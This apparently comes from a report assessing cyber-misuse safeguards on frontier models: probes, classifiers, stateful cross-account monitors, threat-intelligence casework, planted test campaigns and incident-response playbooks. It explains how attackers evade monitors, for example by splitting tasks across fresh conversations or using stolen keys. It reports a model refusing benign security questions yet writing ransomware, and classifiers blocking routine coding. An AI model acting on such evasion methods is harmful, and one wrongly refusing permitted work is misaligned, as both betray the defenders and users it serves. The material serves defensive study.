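To test the Iris probe against jailbreaks, Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam by an automated red-teaming agent from the testing company Gray Swan. Without Iris, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. In the replay, only 0.56% both succeeded and remained unflagged by the end of the model's turn. The agent had attacked Beam without Iris, so it could not learn what Iris would flag. The replay measures how well Iris catches attacks designed to defeat other safeguards, but real attackers would also adapt to Iris.

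The average also hides differences between kinds of harmful behaviour. Of the 88 kinds in the recordings, the agent had succeeded at least once with 77 before monitoring, and 16 of those still had at least one unflagged success once monitoring was applied. Those 16 matter more than the 0.56% average to a criminal who wants one particular result and can make many attempts.

Iris adds little delay, but the smallest slowdown required extra hardware. The team ran Beam on four GPUs and released each part of an answer only after scoring it. With the probe on a fifth GPU and 64 people using the system at once, Beam produced 0.6% less text per second. When the probe shared one of the original four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

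### The monitors around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses probes and text classifiers together to monitor Astra. In higher-risk uses, probes check the model's activations for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the probe flags a harmless answer and the second check correctly clears it, the user has only a short wait.

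OpenAI also scans every conversation with a two-tier system. Fast classifiers first determine whether a message relates to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If so, a model trained to reason about safety policy compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Because the fast classifiers sort by topic, they flag defenders' messages as readily as attackers'. Accuracy for security professionals therefore depends mostly on the reasoning model.

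OpenAI tested this system on deliberately difficult examples: borderline cases based on real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. Experts in cybersecurity and biology checked the examples. OpenAI found the reasoning monitor's performance in these offline tests "comparable" to GPT-5.5, but did not say whether it meant GPT-5.5's monitor or GPT-5.5 itself acting as the monitor. Either way, a monitor that was good enough for GPT-5.5 may be inadequate for the more capable Astra.

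In red-team exercises, four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards through a connection that showed them which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users do not get. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked behaviour that the policy forbids and left the model capable enough to write exploits on ExploitBench. None of the four found a jailbreak that met both criteria during the test period.

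However, OpenAI's own search did find the exploit-development jailbreaks mentioned earlier. Much of its internal testing was done with access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. That access may explain the difference, but so may the amount of effort or a looser standard for what counted as a finding. The outside result is therefore good evidence about what those four teams could find with the access they had, but it does not show that no such jailbreak existed. The 91.5% refusal rate described earlier does not settle the question either, because OpenAI measured it on the model alone, with the classifiers switched off.

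### From test results to daily alarms

When harmful requests are rare, as in the first section's example, most of a detector's flags are wrong. The share that are correct is:

(recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the same service, 100 of every million requests are harmful. A detector with 93% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch 93 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 540 would be correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms would fall to about 1,000, as before. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,750.

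The 93% and 5% resemble the Iris figures, but the 50,000 false alarms are not a forecast for Iris. Its 93.1% is a share of harmful chunks, while its 5% limit is a share of whole conversations from a set of hard cases. Production traffic is mostly easier. At the same thresholds, Iris flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, or about 5,600 in a million. But it flagged 6.93% of the harmless test conversations from Beam's real deployment. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which users and tasks the sample includes.

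The same arithmetic shows why a cascade is appealing. Suppose a text classifier reviews everything the first detector flags, confirming 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. False alarms fall from 50,000 to about 1,000, while catches fall only from 93 to 84. The second classifier has to read only 5% of the traffic. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because different detectors often flag the same harmless requests.

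A higher base rate also makes a flag more likely to be correct. If one request in 100 were harmful, as might be true among accounts already under suspicion, the original detector would be right about once in six flags instead of once in 540. This is a reason to use information about the account as well as the request, as the next section discusses.

Very low false-positive rates are also difficult to prove. One of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no flags.

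### The safety margin

Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin catches harmful requests that score slightly lower than they should. It also limits what a weak jailbreak achieves, because the requests it gets past the classifier were probably harmless anyway. According to Anthropic, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of this kind.

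In the Iris results, catching more harmful conversations meant flagging more harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues also tried allowing flags on only 1% of harmless validation conversations, rather than 5%. Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% raised the share of harmful test conversations caught from 80.2% to 94.1%, and the share of harmless ones flagged from 0.98% to 5.44%. If those rates applied to a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the looser limit would catch 14 more harmful conversations and interrupt about 44,600 more harmless ones, or roughly 3,200 interruptions for each additional catch. With the false-flag rates for ordinary coding sessions, there would be about 340 interruptions for each additional catch.

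Whether either tradeoff is justified depends on the harm that a missed request could do. Interrupting hundreds of coding sessions is easier to justify if it stops an exploit that spreads by itself than if it stops an attack that any public tool could carry out. It also depends on what happens to blocked users. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. For many coding tasks this is an inconvenience, but a defender who needs Fable 5's stronger abilities still can't use them for that request.

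A margin can also make published error rates misleading. Suppose a classifier blocks 200 out of 1,000 harmless security requests, 150 of them inside the margin. If the testers count every harmless request, the false-positive rate is 20%. If they label the 150 as requests the classifier was supposed to block, only 850 remain in the count and the rate is about 6%, although users have the same 200 requests blocked. A safety case should give the first figure when it discusses how much the classifier hinders defenders, even if engineers need the second to find faults.

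### Documented wrongful blocks

In April 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for Git hooks. These are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, for example before a programmer saves a change. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the error message he received. According to the error message, his request appeared to violate the Usage Policy. It suggested editing the request, switching to an older model or applying for an exemption.

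Helton applied and was approved a few days later for dual-use work, though not for tasks such as writing ransomware. He then asked Claude Code to write ransomware, and reports that it did. Within a short time, one user had run into both kinds of mistake: a block on an apparently harmless question and help with something prohibited even to approved users. A system that blocks too much in one place can therefore still block too little in another. Two incidents cannot show how common either mistake was, and they involved Opus 4.7, an older model than Fable 5.

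Anthropic has acknowledged false positives on a larger scale. It wrote that a classifier it added to Fable 5 in June 2026 led to more flags on benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Valentina Palmiotti's complaint, quoted in the previous section, describes the same problem from a user's perspective.

Axios reports that OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop long-running agent tasks after mistaking legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorised behaviour. An agent that stops six hours into a job can waste far more of a user's time than a chatbot that declines one question, so counting each as one false positive understates the difference.

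### What a test result supports

A classifier's test result supports a claim about a stated test set, stated attackers and a stated threshold. For Iris, a claim that the evidence supports would be:

Iris flagged 94.1% of the conversations containing misuse in a test set of 6,282 conversations, which a language model had labelled under Reflection AI's policy. Its thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The attackers received no feedback from the probe.

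To claim that "Iris stops 94% of cyber misuse", the developer would also have to show that real conversations resemble the test set, that attackers who adapt to the probe do little better than those who don't, and that each flag leads to a block before the user gets help. A probe's accuracy on ordinary traffic needs a separate test, because Iris's false-positive rate on coding sessions was about a tenth of its rate on the main test set.

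The developer also has reason to test again when the conditions in any part of the claim change. If staff raise the threshold after complaints from defenders, the old recall figure no longer applies, because the classifier will miss more harmful requests. If the company lets customers submit much longer documents, it should test for the failure that Kramár and colleagues found, even though neither the model nor the probe has changed. And if someone publishes a jailbreak designed to defeat the probe, results from attackers who never encountered it are weak evidence of how well the probe will detect requests that use that jailbreak.

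## What can monitoring of many requests and accounts show?

The classifiers described so far assess one request, answer or conversation at a time, so they can miss misuse that is spread across several conversations or accounts. Suppose a thief wants a company's customer database. The thief uses one account to ask a model which programs are running on a network, a second to have it check which of a set of passwords still work, and a third to request a script that copies a large database in small batches. A system administrator might make any of these requests on an ordinary day, so only someone who read all three together would suspect a theft.

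A stricter filter would not help much, because it would block the administrator too. The developer needs more information, which it can get by keeping earlier requests and looking for connections between them.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on people it had caught misusing its Claude models, describes an Iranian attacker who built malware and phishing pages. The attacker used free accounts spread across 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker divided the work among smaller sessions.

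### Linking requests while the model is running

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind and a monitor to catch it. A stateful monitor keeps a memory of earlier requests.

In one attack, a weaker model receives a hacking exercise and gives small pieces of it to copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Each copy works in a fresh conversation and is not told the purpose. The weaker model could solve none of the chosen exercises alone, but solved between 37% and 40% of them by directing the stronger one. An ordinary monitor nearly always caught attackers who divided the work within a single conversation, but with a modest false-positive rate, it caught only about 20% of the attacks distributed across conversations.

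The stateful monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The system compares the embedding, e, with the average embedding, c, of each existing group of requests, and picks the group with the highest product e · c. If even the best match is too weak, it starts a new group.
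4. It stores the request and its score in that group, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious enough, or the group has collected enough evidence, a language model examines the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the group, whichever accounts they came from. It then allows or refuses the request.

There is enough evidence to review a group when it contains a minimum number of fairly suspicious requests and their scores add up to more than a threshold. In an invented example, the system adds up the five highest scores in a group and triggers a review if the total is above 2.5. Five requests that each score 0.55 add up to 2.75 and trigger a review, even though a filter that blocks single requests at 0.8 would let them all through.

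Comparing a request with a limited number of groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. Few requests needed the final review, so about 99% of all requests took hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues ran a monitor that used the same language model and instructions but had no memory. They hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, taken from records of coding agents and web assistants.

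| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With memory, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Memory helps, and at the stricter setting it halves the false alarms. But Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If the monitor blocked requests, even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 1.47%, would mean refusing 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A company might therefore prefer to use such a monitor to choose cases for review.

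The share of campaigns caught also needs careful interpretation, because Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses even one harmful request in it. After a refusal, an attacker can continue with the rest of the work unless the company acts against the whole group.

The monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At the setting that caught 85% of campaigns, its measured delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a monitor without memory that caught 68.3%. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, since the delay measure counts each missed campaign at its full length.

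Six red-teamers who had full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They found that the monitor sometimes split related requests between neighbouring groups, so no group collected enough evidence quickly. It also kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems.

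The monitor in the exercise also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse versions of the same prompt across accounts. But Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Real customers could trigger a kind of false alarm that may not show up in tests on the harmless data. If 200 students on a security course work on the same exercise in the same week, their requests will be closely related, mildly suspicious and spread over many accounts, much like those in a distributed attack.

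### Reading the records afterwards

Offline monitoring cannot stop a request, but it allows more thorough analysis. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, which the company uses to look for harmful cyber activity, among other things. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs that something is wrong with the account. In the example of the thief, this would work if all three requests came from one account, but not if each came from a different account.

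Anthropic also has a threat-intelligence team that studies the most serious misuse. Its investigators try to find particular people, whereas a classifier detects a type of content. They might start from a sudden spike in an account's activity, a detail in another company's report or a conversation on a hacker forum, then search Anthropic's records for related activity.

People also have to review what the automated systems find. They may need to decide whether an account belongs to a criminal or a penetration tester, or whether five accounts belong to one person. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' difficulties with this kind of work for the US standards agency NIST. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies.

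Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that human reviewers struggle to keep up as a service grows, that qualified staff are hard to hire, and that companies' logs are often scattered across many systems. Scattered logs are a particular problem for monitoring across requests, because nobody can link two requests whose records are in different places and formats. Some workshop attendees also said it was unclear what to do when monitoring detected an anomaly. Rao and colleagues did not measure how common these problems are, and the largest developers may have solved some of them since the workshops.

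When reviewers confirm serious misuse, the provider usually bans the account, but banned users often return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. One person running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. In the uplift model described earlier, each ban delays an attacker's work, and these cases suggest that the delay can be short. What investigators learn about a group's methods may be more useful than the ban, because they can use it to recognise the group when it returns.

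### Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted over nine months in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

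In each case, Anthropic banned accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It also shared information with authorities and other companies when it thought that was appropriate. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

They do provide some evidence about how misuse is discovered. Of the nine influence operations, Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It found the other two after tips, one from a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI about a user who had returned to its platform after a ban. In the virus research case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and investigators following up found a platform serving dozens of researchers. But for most of the cyber cases, which are the most relevant to a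 cyber safety case, Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention.

An account may reveal little about its user. In spring 2026, for example, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The activist did not have to pass any identity check, because they used stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners.

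An attacker used Claude-based agents to gather information about targets, review code and check one another's findings. The attacker also used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. The attacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors. The attacker then combined this with data from older breaches to build a site where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

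The campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. Vetting would not have stopped it, since the customers who owned the keys were presumably honest, and a ban would have punished them. Much of the work also looked like ordinary programming, such as building a search engine. A better clue would have been a sudden change in a key's use, or the same targets and tools appearing under the keys of unrelated customers. A company has to compare records across customers to notice that kind of overlap.

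### What other companies' reports add

OpenAI publishes shorter reports on fewer cases. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation built around a fake think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign.

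The Russian campaign also shows that conversations with ChatGPT may reveal only part of an influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign included a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. They seem to have written much of the centre's published material themselves, without AI. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that it can no longer observe influence operations once they go live.

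Google also sees attacks from the victims' side, because its security business, Mandiant, investigates them. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes attackers moving from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents run multi-stage attacks, which agrees with what Anthropic found in its own records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of both Google's Gemini and other companies' AI tools.

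Evidence from victims could help a developer estimate how many campaigns its monitoring misses. Suppose investigators working for victims identify ten campaigns that used a developer's model, and the developer had already found four of them. That suggests its monitoring catches about 40% of campaigns, so if it has found 20 in total, the true number is probably around 50. The estimated detection rate is likely to be too high, because careless attackers are easier for both victims and the developer to notice. The method also requires companies to share their findings, and attendees at Rao and colleagues' workshop complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

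### What does finding nothing prove?

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Attackers may have stayed away from those models, the safeguards may have stopped them, or the monitoring may have missed them. How reassuring the result is depends on how likely a campaign was in the first place and how often the monitoring would have caught one.

Suppose 200 companies each offer a model, and half of them have a serious campaign running on it. If their monitoring catches 90% of campaigns, it misses 10 of the 100. Those 10 companies and the 100 with no campaign all find nothing, so a company that finds nothing still has a 10 in 110 chance, or about 9%, of hosting a campaign. If monitoring catches only 30%, it misses 70 campaigns, and the chance is 70 in 170, or about 41%.

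In general, if p is the chance of a campaign before anyone looks and d is the share of campaigns that monitoring catches, the chance that remains after finding nothing is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

This assumes that investigators never mistake harmless activity for a campaign. The table gives the result for several values.

| Chance before looking | Monitoring catches 90% | Monitoring catches 60% | Monitoring catches 30% |
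|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 78% | 86% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a popular and capable model, since so many groups have tried to misuse AI. If a company with such a model finds no misuse, it has more reason to doubt its monitoring than to be reassured.

Anthropic has some evidence that its safeguards on Fable drive people away. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities for use in their own model, then gave up. They moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. But they were trying to copy a model, and criminals who want to break into a network might be more persistent. Fable had also launched only in June, near the end of the period. Without a figure for the share of campaigns that Anthropic's monitoring catches,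 nobody outside the company can place that monitoring in the table. METR, an outside evaluation group, came to think that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted campaigns

Real traffic alone is not enough to calculate the catch rate, because nobody has a list of the campaigns that went unnoticed. Rao and colleagues describe the same problem for AI monitoring in general, saying that correct labels for real-world data are often late, expensive or unavailable.

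A developer can test its monitoring by planting attack campaigns of its own. Employees or contractors pose as attackers, using ordinary accounts and targeting only systems set up for the test. The reviewers do not know which cases are tests, and the developer counts how many of the planted campaigns they find.

If monitoring misses a share m of such campaigns, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching 300 in a row is about 5%. A developer that plants 300 test campaigns and catches them all can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. Catching 29 out of 29 is enough to say with the same confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%.

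But the tests have to be independent. If staff produce 300 campaigns from one template, the monitoring may catch all of them for the same reason, and the developer has learned little more than it would from one. The result also applies only to campaigns like those planted. If none of the tests involves a stolen key, the developer can't infer from a perfect score how the monitoring would handle the case of the French-speaking activist.

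Each test should also be a whole campaign that goes through the whole process, including human review. If a classifier correctly flags a planted request but a tired reviewer dismisses the alert, a test of the classifier alone would count that as a success, even though the campaign would have continued. Realistic campaigns that last for weeks are expensive to stage, so a developer may be able to afford 30 a year but not 300. Its safety case should then make the weaker claim.

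### Traffic that the developer cannot examine

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not normally store their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still block a request while the model is running, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even for these customers. Its staff could therefore see that an account had set off 20 warnings in a week, but might have no conversations to read. Linking mildly suspicious requests would be even harder, because the method Brown and colleagues tested needs the earlier text for its final review.

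Customers can also use a developer's models through a cloud company. Claude, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some organisations that use it there also have zero data retention.

Unofficial resellers cause a different problem, because many people may share one account. Anthropic found a reseller account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer was drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A summary of the account would have mixed that person's work with everyone else's.

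These gaps limit what a planted test can show. Suppose monitoring catches 90% of campaigns where the developer keeps records, but a third of all campaigns run where it keeps none. If monitoring catches none of that third, its overall catch rate is 60%. If a campaign was as likely as not before monitoring, the chance that one exists after monitoring finds nothing is then 29%, instead of the 9% that a 90% overall catch rate would give.

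Monitoring doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no requests to examine and has no account to ban. Rao and colleagues report that their attendees named tracking these models' effects as an unsolved problem. A similar limit applies to software that people build with a monitored model and then run elsewhere. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system kept working because it ran on local models.

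A developer that releases a model's weights can still try to make the model itself less dangerous, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Unlike a classifier, this measure would stay with the model after someone downloads it, but a skilled user might restore some of the missing knowledge with further training.

A safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to rest on an inability argument rather than on monitoring, and that argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

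### Privacy and how long to keep records

Keeping records of everyone's conversations to catch a few criminals puts honest customers' private information at risk. The records may contain medical details, trade secrets or unreleased code, and the longer a company stores them, the more there is to steal or misuse. Rao and colleagues' attendees wanted monitoring that did not invade users' privacy, but the less detail a company keeps, the less its investigators can learn.

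On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced a data retention requirement for its most capable models that applied to organisations with zero data retention, including those using Claude through cloud companies. It dropped the requirement in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses had complained that the rule made it hard to use those models with sensitive information.

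Anthropic's replacement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, control the encryption keys and have all reviews done automatically. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases and to give eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was available to them. In August, OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, which Willing describes as a way to monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

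These systems could remove much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring within a single customer's traffic, but comparing traffic between customers may remain difficult. If an attacker uses keys stolen from five companies, and each company keeps its records under its own encryption, someone still has to combine the five sets of evidence. A safety case that relies on such a system should include planted campaigns that span more than one customer.

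The right retention period depends on how slowly attackers work. Suppose a campaign sends 40 mildly suspicious requests, evenly spread over 30 days, and the monitor triggers a review when it has records of 15 related requests. If the company deletes records after seven days, the monitor never has more than ten, and the campaign finishes unnoticed. If the company keeps records for two weeks, the review happens on the twelfth day, and keeping them for a year would not make it happen sooner.

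Longer storage helps after a tip, when investigators want to know what else a group has done and how long it has been active. One compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep the suspicious ones for longer. That protects the privacy of most customers, but what is kept then depends on the first classifier's scores. If attackers learn to send requests that score low, the company will quickly delete the evidence.

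## What should a developer do when a safeguard fails?

When attackers get past a safeguard, how quickly the developer responds depends largely on decisions it made beforehand, such as who may switch off a feature outside working hours.

An early account of how to prepare came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. They adapted a NIST guide to computer security incidents, and limited their advice to models whose access the developer controls. For a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks, their process comes down to seven steps:

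1. Prepare. The developer decides which failures to expect, which events will trigger a response and who makes each decision. It also agrees on backups with customers who cannot afford an interruption.
2. Detect. Staff follow the monitoring, repeat tests of the model, and collect reports from users, researchers and the news.
3. Judge severity. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity, such as a planted test. Then they estimate how much harm could follow.
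4. Contain. The developer stops the harm from spreading, for example by banning an account or suspending a feature.
5. Correct. Engineers repair the fault, then test that the repair works and has not caused new problems.
6. Notify. The developer tells customers, authorities and other companies whose models may have the same weakness.
7. Learn. Staff look for the root cause, ask why the threat model missed it and revise the threat model.

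The order of steps in the response is flexible. O'Brien and colleagues would alert the relevant authorities at the start and contact customers with safety-critical systems before anyone else.

Containing the incident does not take an exploit away from an attacker who already has it. But if the developer's records show which flaw the model exploited, the developer can warn the software's maker, and the exploit will stop working against anyone who installs the maker's patch.

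Security staff may delay containment to learn who an attacker is and how they work. If the attacker has jailbroken a model, the delay lets harmful requests through, so a safety case should count it as part of the failure.

### What later work has added

Work from 2026 mostly keeps this sequence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the same NIST guide but deals with AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures that people authorise one at a time, because an adversary adapts to each one.

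Criminals also adapt, which is a reason to leave decisions to people. But some attacks take only hours, so a developer can let software suspend a feature when alerts pass a threshold and have staff decide what happens next.

Gruetzemacher also argues that responders should remove the threat before they relax containment, since otherwise the original danger returns. For example, if a company suspends help with exploits on Friday and restores it on Monday without repairing the filter, an attacker can get past the filter again.

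Experts still consider preparation for incidents a gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank possible work on AI security. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing information about incidents second for importance. The ranking reflects expert opinion and does not measure what playbooks achieve. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for better preparation to respond when safeguards fail.

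### From one account to the whole model

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five groups. The table applies them to cyber misuse.

| Correction | Example | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an attacker's account, or admit only approved customers | Small for a correct ban, but an approved list shuts out everyone else |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Long agent tasks slow down or stop |
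| Restrict a capability or feature | Suspend help with exploits | Defenders lose a tool, while most other customers notice little |
| Restrict uses | Stop the model from operating other software | Products that rely on agents stop working |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model | Every product built on the model fails unless it has a backup |

The right response depends on how the attack works. A cap on prompts would slow an agent that needs thousands of requests to break into a network, but would do almost nothing to stop a jailbreak that produces a working exploit in one answer.

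Developers can also combine corrections, for example by withdrawing a model from the public during a serious incident but keeping it running for emergency services. This works only if the approved accounts are secure. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company rejects such an exemption because attackers could break into the approved accounts and keep using the model.

Shutdown is the surest way to stop misuse of a model, but also the most disruptive for customers. It can break their products and drive them to a competitor, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. The disruption also grows as more people build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could depend on either.

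O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, because such a guarantee could push a company to restore a dangerous model too soon.

An older model is a good fallback only if it does not share the problem. The same jailbreak may work on it, so the best choice is a model too weak to do the harmful task. The developer then relies on an inability argument while it repairs its safeguards.

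### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

To choose a proportionate correction, staff have to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a security expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to sort good answers from useless ones.
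- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

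Staff add the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, which rates CJS-0.

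The calculated level is provisional and acts as a floor, so staff may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it:

- The model produced something dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
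- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired findings.

The floor is a sensible precaution, because a company that would lose money by restricting its model has a motive to argue for a lower rating. But it applies only to the last step. A company can still give a low score on one of the axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the process.

### The Log4Shell example, worked through

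Anthropic's Log4Shell example, described earlier, shows why the rating depends on the date. In the version set in December 2021, no other tool can find the flaw, so the capability gain is high.

The other axes depend on the technique. Suppose it works only for this flaw, and the researcher who discovered it reports it in confidence. Breadth and discoverability would then both score 0, keeping the total low. But Log4Shell was a new critical flaw in software used almost everywhere, so staff would have good reason to raise the level. If the technique later leaked, discoverability would rise from 0 to the maximum, and staff would have to recalculate the level.

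In the present-day version, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

A developer should record the date of each rating and the tools it used for comparison. Confidential findings need particular care, because an attacker could independently discover the same technique even if the researcher keeps it secret.

### Would different scorers agree?

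Developers currently rate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many frontier developers, so this is the view of someone whose work involves reporting such findings.

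Judgements about the seriousness of a safeguard failure can differ widely. In the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026, Anthropic considered the reported jailbreak minor, while the US government responded with export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the finding at Anthropic's request, thought the technique was easy but that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

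The CJS scale would have separated some of these questions. People could have agreed on a high score for ease of weaponization while still arguing about capability gain. But the scale does not include the benefit to defenders, which was central to Moussouris's argument. That omission may be right for a measure of severity, but it means a developer cannot use a rating alone to decide whether to withdraw a model.

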